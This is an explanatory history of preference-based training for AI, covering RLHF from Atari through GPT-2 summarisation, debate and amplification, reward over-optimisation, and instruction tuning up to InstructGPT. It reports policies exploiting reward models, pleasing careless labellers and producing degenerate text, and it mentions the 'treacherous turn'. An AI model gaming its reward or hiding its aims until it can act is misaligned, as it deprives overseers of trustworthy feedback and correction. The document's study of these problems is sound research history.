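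The standard tasks took half an hour to five hours of a person's time. The clips for one Atari game covered about 275,000 of the 50 million steps the system played, or roughly 0.5%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so the cost of human judgement no longer ruled out the approach.

The timing of the feedback mattered. In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model therefore learned only from a beginner's clumsy behaviour, and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally went on forever. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) includes a result from a later experiment, in which researchers stopped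 updating a fully trained reward model and trained a new Atari player against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the player's actual score collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they have a chance to correct the reward model, as long as they can see that something is wrong.

### Why Christiano worked on a method he expected to fail

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which was circulating by January 2023, Christiano wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to produce actions they rate highly. In his interview with Filan, he called learning from comparisons the most basic technique of this kind. He also liked that it makes plain its assumption that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better.

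He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and thought they might prove unworkable. One reason was that consequences are hard to evaluate. Another was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can do serious harm, and then acts too quickly for anyone to stop it. He already had possible fixes in mind, but they also involved learning from expensive feedback. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they weren't interested in how the approach might fail later. He wrote that he worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

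The essay also argues for starting with the basic version because it is hard to persuade people that RLHF will fail in a particular way before anyone has built it or seen it fail. Once a working system exists, researchers can find out which of the predicted problems are real. Christiano had considered using only synthetic feedback for the first experiment, but his manager, Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano planned to move on to language models within about a year, but it took much longer.

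When he wrote this, he was answering other researchers who argued that RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable. That is a reason for some caution about his account, because a method is easier to defend if it was only ever a first step. The 2017 paper cites the safety concern, but it presents the method as progress towards practical uses of reinforcement learning and doesn't describe it as a stopgap.

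A 2018 interview from his time at OpenAI supports him, though. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he warned about training AI to get users "to press the button saying that the AI did well". He said a weak AI only has to do something that looks good to you, but it's much harder to define the right behaviour for one that is smarter than you. He gave the example of an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies it with physics no one can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up whatever such an AI could offer. The interview shows that he held this view within about a year of the experiments, but the evidence here that he held it in 2015 is his own later account.

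### Helping people judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei placed the backflip in the middle of a scale of difficulty. The easy end has tasks people can do themselves, such as labelling a photograph. The backflip is harder because people can't steer the robot through one, though they can see whether it has done one. The hard end has answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice, so a system trained on human preferences may learn to produce answers that only look right. In 2018, Christiano and others published three proposals for this hardest case, all of which use AI to help the human judge.

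*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the AI they are training. The person splits a question into smaller ones, gives these to the copies and combines their answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better assistants for the next round. At first the person does all the work, but over many rounds the AI should come to approximate what a huge team of people could do together. The researchers tested the idea on five mathematical puzzles. In one, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. That question splits easily, since you can ask where the item is after 32 shuffles and then where another 32 would take it. The AI learned the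 puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. However, the researchers pointed out that a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real problems this way.

Debate sets two AI systems against each other in front of a human judge. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to assess only this one line of argument, because each side has an incentive to raise the most damaging point. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and a judge can in theory settle questions that they could never have answered alone. Suppose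 Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Bob says the count is wrong for one half of the range, then for one half of that half, until they disagree about a single number that the judge can check. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating systems chose which pixels to reveal. This showed that competition can select useful evidence, but pixels can't mislead a judge in the way that arguments can mislead a person. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge is an empirical question. Theoretical work on debate has continued, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites new versions of the game from 2023 and 2025.

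Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, stays closest to the 2017 method. People first train simple assistants on their own judgements, then use those assistants to help them judge a more capable system, and repeat the process. Without assistants, a person training an AI to write fantasy novels, for example, would have to read a whole novel for every piece of feedback. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, which are all easier than writing the book. Leike and colleagues described the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward in place of imitation. It assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. They noted that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it, unless the AI also has to explain its answer. The assistants must also cover everything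 that matters, because the system may do anything with a quality that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues presented the method as a research direction, not a finished plan, and left open whether small mistakes in one generation of assistants would lead to larger ones in the next.

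## How did preference training reach language models?

Christiano planned to move from Atari games to language models because he thought language was the most important domain for studying RLHF, and alignment more broadly. The plan eventually led to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which gives two reasons for choosing language. First, people often express what they value in words, so giving an AI a complicated goal will probably require language. Second, methods such as debate and amplification, in which AI systems help people judge, need systems that can talk to the judge.

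In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build a first prototype with LSTMs, the older type of network that Dai and Le had used. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, and he was even more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right place to do this. In 2018 he started a larger team. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version by the middle of that year and a first version of amplification by the end, but he estimates that he was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The work took longer partly because GPT-2 was still under development, so the team had to build much of its own infrastructure.

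### Rewards for text outside OpenAI

Meanwhile, academic researchers were looking for better rewards for text. Many summarisation systems were trained on ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Böhm, Gao and colleagues compared ROUGE with people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). More than half of the summaries that counted as good under ROUGE were not good according to the ratings. They then trained a reward model on the ratings, and the best version used the same pairwise formula as the 2017 experiments. Reinforcement learning with this model produced summaries that people rated higher than those from systems trained on ROUGE.

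Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on a fixed collection of past conversations. They thought that asking people to rate each reply with a button would not scale, so they took the reward from the conversation itself, for example from how positive the person sounded and how long they kept chatting. The chatbots couldn't try out a strange reply during training and learn that it failed, so the researchers penalised them for straying from a pre-trained model. Natasha Jaques had already used such a penalty in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), with rewards based on music theory. The OpenAI team took the idea of the penalty from these two papers.

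### Training GPT-2 on people's choices

Ziegler and colleagues used the second-largest version of GPT-2. They give its size as 774 million parameters, slightly more than the 762 million in the GPT-2 paper. Their basic procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-2 writes four responses to the same text, and a labeller picks the best. Offering four choices instead of two makes better use of the time the labeller spends reading the text.
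2. A copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer becomes the reward model, and learns to predict the labellers' choices.
3. The PPO algorithm trains another copy of GPT-2, the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. It gets two million attempts.

The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. But good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy's writing changed.

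If the reward model gives the four responses scores r₁ to r₄, its predicted probability that the labeller picks the first is

P(1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give the first response a 53% chance.

In the third step, the policy's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

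Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the response's probability under the policy, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times more likely than the original model to write a response, the reward for that response falls by 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, in units called nats.

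The KL penalty keeps the policy's writing varied, since otherwise the best strategy would be to produce the highest-scoring response every time. It also keeps responses similar to those the labellers have judged, because the reward model's scores may be unreliable for very different ones. For tasks in which labellers judged only the style of a text, the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

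In a test without the penalty, the reward was a program's estimate of how positive the text sounded. The policy had to continue a passage about a woman who would always love a man for what he had given her. It wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and a second sample was identical.

### What the penalised reward favours

The formula for the reward also tells us what a perfectly trained policy would do. Take a single prompt, so that x can be left out. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible, where the sums run over all possible responses:

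J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ρ(y))

The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues state that the best policy is proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). Written out in full, it is

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for r(y):

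r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into J(π) makes the terms with ρ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term is the same for every policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. So J is largest when π equals π*.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof along these lines. Korbak and colleagues point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the result has the form of a Bayesian update. The original model's probabilities are the prior, and the reward is the evidence that raises some of them and lowers others.

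Suppose there are only two possible answers. The original model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the first answer keeps a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the second answer a probability of about 0.45.

| β | Probability of the second answer | KL divergence from the original model |
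|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 2.30 nats |

The same difference in scores can therefore shift the probabilities slightly or almost eliminate one of the answers, depending on β. The formula also multiplies the original probabilities, so an answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

Real training only approximates this optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible result by drawing many responses from the original model and reweighting them. After two million attempts, the policy was still well short of this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

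### Smiling constables and copied sentences

Training worked well on the style tasks, in which the policy continued excerpts from books and labellers picked the happiest continuation or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive one. After the policy was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons made little difference. One excerpt ends with three people facing a senior constable at the counter of a police station, and the constable smiles in all three of the trained model's continuations printed in the paper.

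For comparison, the team trained another policy with a ready-made reward, the scores of a program that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time.

Summaries were harder. The team used news articles and Reddit posts, which often include the poster's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). With 60,000 labels, the policy produced summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the policy was mostly copying. Word-for-word copies from the source made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. They called such models "smart copiers" because the models usually skipped greetings and other introductory text. Labellers slightly preferred summaries that simply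 copied the first three sentences of the source to the policy's.

Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. That model paraphrased more, but often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had given no instructions about copying, so the policy may have learned to copy because it was the easiest way to avoid mistakes.

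This doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is much quicker than judging a summary. They had missed this partly because labelling and training ran at the same time, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeller's answers before they identified that person. The policy had learned to please labellers who were not judging what the researchers wanted them to judge. In a later check on Reddit summaries, two researchers chose the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

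In a worse case, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever the labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text remained fluent. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting labellers stop a run, as Toyota workers can halt the production line by pulling a cord.

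Before there was a product to defend, Ziegler and colleagues described preference training for language as "important both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, imitation doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, and nobody can define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it. On the safety side, they called their work a step towards debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling.

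### Fixing the labels

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), kept the basic method, but the researchers put much more effort into the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, which gave them time to check the work. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On pairs of summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

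They trained only on Reddit posts, because copying a post's opening sentences makes a poor summary. The models were smaller versions of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate human-written summaries through supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty then measured how far further training moved the model from this fine-tuned version, as it later did for InstructGPT.

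Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, partly because it had learned to write longer summaries. With length corrected for, labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. It also worked on news articles without further training, and did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

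Reddit users wrote these summaries of their own posts, often not very well, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also does not show whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning or from better human data. Testing this would have required an equal number of high-quality demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect.

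Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran a version of that test on short passages from books, with the same labellers providing demonstrations and comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as demonstrations. This is fairly good evidence that, at least for summaries, reinforcement learning adds something once a model has learned the basics of a task by imitation.

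### Optimising the reward model too hard

An earlier Atari experiment had shown that a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues tested their own reward models for such mistakes. One test used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. About two-thirds of the time, the smaller reward model scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end. The larger model mostly avoided that error, but both undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it.

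To find out how much this matters, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. At first, more optimisation improved the summaries. Then quality fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and at the weakest penalties the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

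The summaries from the far end of this curve convey the rough gist of a post, but in a bizarre style. One describes a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. The same misspelling appears in a summary about a landlord and a broken fridge, and in another about a password left saved on a work computer. Many of the summaries from this end of the curve finish by begging for help, usually spelled "halp".

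Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the point at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. Measuring the true reward takes a lot of human labelling. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained other reward models to imitate its judgements. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

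gold score = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on details such as the size of the imitating reward model. The score starts at zero, rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. If a were three times b, for example, the peak would come at about 55 nats, and the gain would have disappeared by about 400.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty could keep a policy from moving too far from the starting model, but did not make the movement more useful. At any given distance, the penalty raised the policy's score from the imitating reward model without measurably improving its gold score. The gap between the two scores was about the same for larger policies.

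Their results come from a simulation, so the exact formula may not hold for human judges, although the rise and fall matches what Stiennon and colleagues saw with real labellers. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferences and found that the same formula fitted their results, with GPT-4 as the judge.

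Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. A summariser that invents facts is easy to catch and does little harm, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the results. Christiano later wrote that the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, while others worked on tasks that people would need AI help to judge.

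### Summarising books that the labellers had not read

A labeller only has to read a Reddit post to judge a summary of it. Wu and colleagues trained on books averaging more than 100,000 words, and estimated that asking people to read a whole book for each judgement would cost over 50 times as much. They therefore chose book summaries as a test of scalable oversight.

They divided the task. A program cuts the book into short passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries into a new text for the model to summarise, and the process repeats until there is one summary of the whole book. Labellers compare summaries of one piece of text at a time. After the first round, that text consists of the model's earlier summaries, so the model helps people supervise it, much as in recursive reward modelling. Wu and colleagues also described the method as a form of iterated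 amplification in which the way of splitting the task is fixed in advance.

They tested it with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. For this test, two labellers read each book. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and more than 15% a 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes received too. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Mistakes in the early summaries carried over into the later ones. Training on every level of the process worked no better than training on the first part of each book.

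The experiment showed that people can train a model on a task too long for them to check in full, but some of the failures came from splitting the books into passages. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model reported a marriage proposal because it had only that passage, and the dance is clear only from the rest of the chapter. Wu and colleagues also worried about books in which love or resentment builds through many small details. Each detail may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so a labeller checking that summary would have no reason to object if it was left out.

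## Why was instruction tuning developed?

GPT-3 did many tasks much better when the prompt contained worked examples than when it contained only a request. In 2021 researchers published several ways to close that gap by fine-tuning. Academic researchers and a team at Google wanted models that could do tasks they had never trained on, while OpenAI wanted control over how its models behaved. Both groups trained models to predict written outputs token by token, but they got the outputs from different sources and judged the results differently.

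### Instructions written for crowdworkers

The GPT-2 team had thought that learning from many labelled tasks at once would take far more tasks than anyone had combined. By 2021, researchers had built many more labelled datasets by paying crowdworkers, who learn a new task by reading instructions and a few examples. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model could learn new tasks the same way.

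Natural Instructions is a collection of 61 tasks and 193,000 examples, made by splitting the original crowdworker instructions for nine datasets into single steps. One question-answering dataset, QASC, became six tasks, including combining facts, writing a question and inventing a wrong answer. Each task comes with a definition, and most also have warnings about what to avoid and examples of good and bad answers.

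The researchers then fine-tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on some of the tasks and tested it on others. In each test, the model received an instruction and an input and had to produce the output. The instruction corresponds to "task" in the GPT-2 paper's formula, P(output | input, task). The scores below are out of 100 and use a version of ROUGE, the overlap measure from the work on summaries.

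| Tasks kept out of training | BART tuned without instructions | BART tuned with instructions | GPT-3 given the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks chosen at random | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All question-writing tasks | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from QASC | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Writing questions for QASC | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Instructions helped in every test. Training on more tasks also helped, but only when the instructions were part of the input. Instructions helped most when the rest of the input did not indicate what kind of answer was needed. On classification tasks, BART scored 0 without instructions and 50 with a one-sentence prompt and a definition. Copies of BART trained separately on each test task still did much better, averaging 66.

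BART's lead over GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times its size, is less impressive than it looks. GPT-3 did badly partly because the instructions included examples of wrong answers. Without those examples, its score on the random selection rose from 24 to 44, while BART's rose only from 32 to 35. Mishra and colleagues also label GPT-3 "not fine-tuned", but they used davinci-instruct, a version OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

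### Turning datasets into instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues described a larger experiment at Google. They called the method instruction tuning and the model FLAN. They wanted the model to perform better on prompts with no worked examples, which they thought would open large models to a broader audience.

They took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template is an instruction with gaps that a program fills from the dataset, so a film review labelled "positive" becomes a request to judge the review, followed by the right answer. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking for a review with a given sentiment. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the researchers listed the options in the prompt, because otherwise the model might divide its probability among many ways of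 saying "yes".

Wei and colleagues also had to decide what counted as a new task, because a model trained on one set of film reviews has already had plenty of practice for another. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model without any of that cluster's datasets. Sometimes they left out a related cluster too, as when they removed the datasets about recognising paraphrases before testing whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another.

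FLAN started from a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples, and on 10 when only GPT-3 was given them. Those counts use the prompt template that had done best on a separate set of labelled examples, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Comparing FLAN with its own base model shows the effect of the training more clearly, and FLAN did better on most datasets. The exceptions were tasks that consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph, where it improved in only three of seven tests. Pre-training already prepares a model for those tasks, so an instruction adds little.

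To test whether the gains came from the instructions or just from fine-tuning on labelled data, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs marked only with the names of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on new tasks. Adding more task clusters to the training data generally improved the results, and the improvement had not levelled off at seven clusters, the most they tried.

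A month later, a large collaboration that included Hugging Face and Brown University presented T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). The team questioned how much of GPT-3's ability to perform tasks came from ordinary prose. Some web pages are lists of trivia questions with answers, so training on them directly teaches a model to answer trivia questions. If models were already benefiting from such pages, deliberate training on tasks might produce the same ability in a much smaller model. The team also wanted a model that was less sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

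Sanh and colleagues put out an open call for templates and encouraged variety. Thirty-six contributors took part, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. One template presents the user as an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. It was not trained on any of the four types of task used in the main test, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Sanh and colleagues reported its median score over all their templates, so a lucky choice of wording does not explain the result.

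GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on how a question was worded. On a yes-or-no test written in ten versions, it scored 58.8% with the version from the GPT-3 paper and close to chance with the other nine, with a median of about 53%. Training T0 on more wordings per dataset raised its median score on most of the new datasets and usually narrowed the gap between its scores on the best and worst wordings.

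### The effect on small models

Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of five sizes. Instruction tuning made the two largest, with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, substantially better at new tasks, but it made the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse. They tentatively suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

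Sanh and colleagues saw improvement with T0 at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a simple size limit. They suggested two reasons why their results differed from FLAN's. T0's base model had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, which often prepares a model for fine-tuning better than predicting the next word does. Their templates also varied more in length and creativity than Google's. They left the question of which reason mattered to later work. FLAN's result is therefore good evidence that instruction tuning can harm a small model, but it doesn't show that this always happens.

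Alignment was a minor theme in this work. The three papers mainly study how well a model generalises, and they measure success by accuracy or overlap with reference answers on established tests. Wei and colleagues did warn that labelled datasets can carry biases into a model, and that making models easier to use could increase their risks as well as their benefits. They suggested fine-tuning to reduce bias as future work and cited an OpenAI study that had tried it.

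### Demonstrations of wanted behaviour

OpenAI had started from its customers' needs. In January 2021, before any of these papers appeared, it released an early InstructGPT in its API. Ouyang and colleagues say that this version was trained only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Customers seldom wrote their GPT-3 prompts as instructions, so labellers made up the first instructions for the demonstrations. They based some on the uses that people had described when applying for access to the API.

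After OpenAI released the early model, customers typed instructions into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI took prompts from there for the next round of training. The final set for supervised fine-tuning had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from labellers. When writing responses, the labellers also had to consider whether an answer was true or potentially harmful. OpenAI explained these aims in January 2022, a year after it released the early model.

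Solaiman and Dennison (2021) described fine-tuning more clearly as a means of control in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, which Wei and colleagues cited. They wanted to move GPT-3's behaviour towards a chosen set of values with as little data as possible. Training a new model from scratch for every set of values would be far too expensive.

They chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down the position a model should take on each. For human characteristics, the model should treat attractiveness as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten addressed categories where GPT-3 had done poorly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 covered broad subjects like history and technology, and one asked why San Francisco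 doesn't build more housing.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on these answers. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored new answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the advantage grew with model size. Their answers also scored as less toxic on an automatic test. On most tests of ability, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its original accuracy.

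Some of this improvement came simply from training on good writing. Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned a second set of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, and their toxicity scores fell between those of the other two groups. The remaining difference is evidence that the chosen values had an effect. But the test questions came from the same eight categories that the researchers set out to improve, and had the same question-and-answer format as the training data, so it is less certain how far such a small dataset changes behaviour elsewhere.

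In a separate test of the words the models most often used to describe groups of people, fine-tuning sometimes replaced one stereotype with another. The original models' most common words for Jewish people included insults and "Holocaust", while the fine-tuned models favoured "Intelligence". The method also requires someone to choose the values. Solaiman and Dennison based theirs on US and international human rights law, and acknowledged that this reflected one cultural perspective. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of the values in GPT-3's output, welcomed the close human involvement but called the process costly and said the results depend on the values of the engineers, writers and raters.

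### Testing the two kinds of data against each other

To compare these approaches directly, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, using about a million examples from each. They then gave these models and their own instructions from OpenAI's customers, and asked labellers which responses they preferred. The baseline was GPT-3 fine-tuned on OpenAI's demonstrations.

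| Model | How often labellers preferred it to the baseline |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 26.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 29.8% |
| InstructGPT, with reinforcement learning | 73.4% |

A model as good as the baseline would score 50%. The FLAN and T0 models lost about seven comparisons out of ten, which is a substantial gap, though Ouyang and colleagues describe them as only "slightly worse" than the baseline. Both models did better than GPT-3, which had not been fine-tuned, and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt.

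All the models in the comparison began as the same GPT-3, so the gap comes from the later training. The amount of data can't explain it, because the demonstrations covered only about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to a mismatch between academic tasks and what customers wanted. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of customers' use. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, and a program can't easily mark a poem or a list of career ideas. The researchers also thought that public datasets lacked variety in the kinds of requests real users make.

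The test suited OpenAI's own data. The demonstrations answered prompts from the same source as the test prompts, though from different customers, and labellers from the group that wrote the demonstrations judged the results. The test therefore shows that demonstrations were better preparation for OpenAI's customers, but not that they were better for tasks in general. Ouyang and colleagues thought the broadest instruction-following model would use both kinds of data.

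### How the two lines came together

The academic collections kept growing. *The Flan Collection* (2023) combined the original FLAN data with T0's templates, an expanded version of Natural Instructions and other sources. It also mixed prompts with and without worked examples. Models trained on the combined data did better than those trained on the earlier collections, often by a wide margin, including on tests kept out of training.

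Human-written data remained hard to get, because people had to think of new tasks and people with the right knowledge had to write good answers. *Self-Instruct* (2022) proposed giving most of this work to a language model. People write 175 tasks, and a base model uses them as examples to write more, along with the answers. A program removes poor or repetitive ones, and the model then trains on the rest. Some instructions need a separate text to work on, while others are complete in themselves, like a request for an essay about school safety. The tasks can therefore resemble customers' requests as well as academic tests. The paper's subtitle calls this "aligning" language models, a word that FLAN's researchers had not used for teaching a model to follow instructions.

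Later projects varied which parts of the data a model wrote. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) explains that Alpaca used Self-Instruct to produce new requests but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca's data therefore passed on the behaviour of a model already trained to follow instructions. The same paper extended Self-Instruct to generate adversarial requests on many topics, returning from task variety to the question of how a model should behave. Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta kept human writing for the answers in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023). They took passages from the web, had a model write an instruction that each passage could answer, and used the model again to select the best pairs.

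As these sources mixed, "instruction tuning" came to mean more than converting academic datasets with templates. It now usually means fine-tuning a model on instructions and responses from any source, whether people or other models wrote them. "Supervised fine-tuning" (SFT) refers to the training method, whatever the examples contain. In discussions of chat assistants the two terms often refer to the same stage, but not all SFT is instruction tuning. For example, Stiennon and colleagues first trained GPT-3 models to imitate summaries of Reddit posts. This was SFT but not instruction tuning, because the models were learning a single task rather than learning to follow a range of instructions.

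## What was the combined recipe built to do?

OpenAI's first instruction-following model learned only from demonstrations. Its summarisation models also learned from comparisons, but only for one task. InstructGPT combined both methods. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that a separate team, led by Ryan Lowe, formed to apply the summarisation method in production. Ouyang and colleagues, whose team leads were Lowe and Jan Leike, describe InstructGPT as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. So a safety team was doing research on a product that OpenAI was already selling, and the data, training and tests are evidence of what it wanted from the model.

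### Collecting the data

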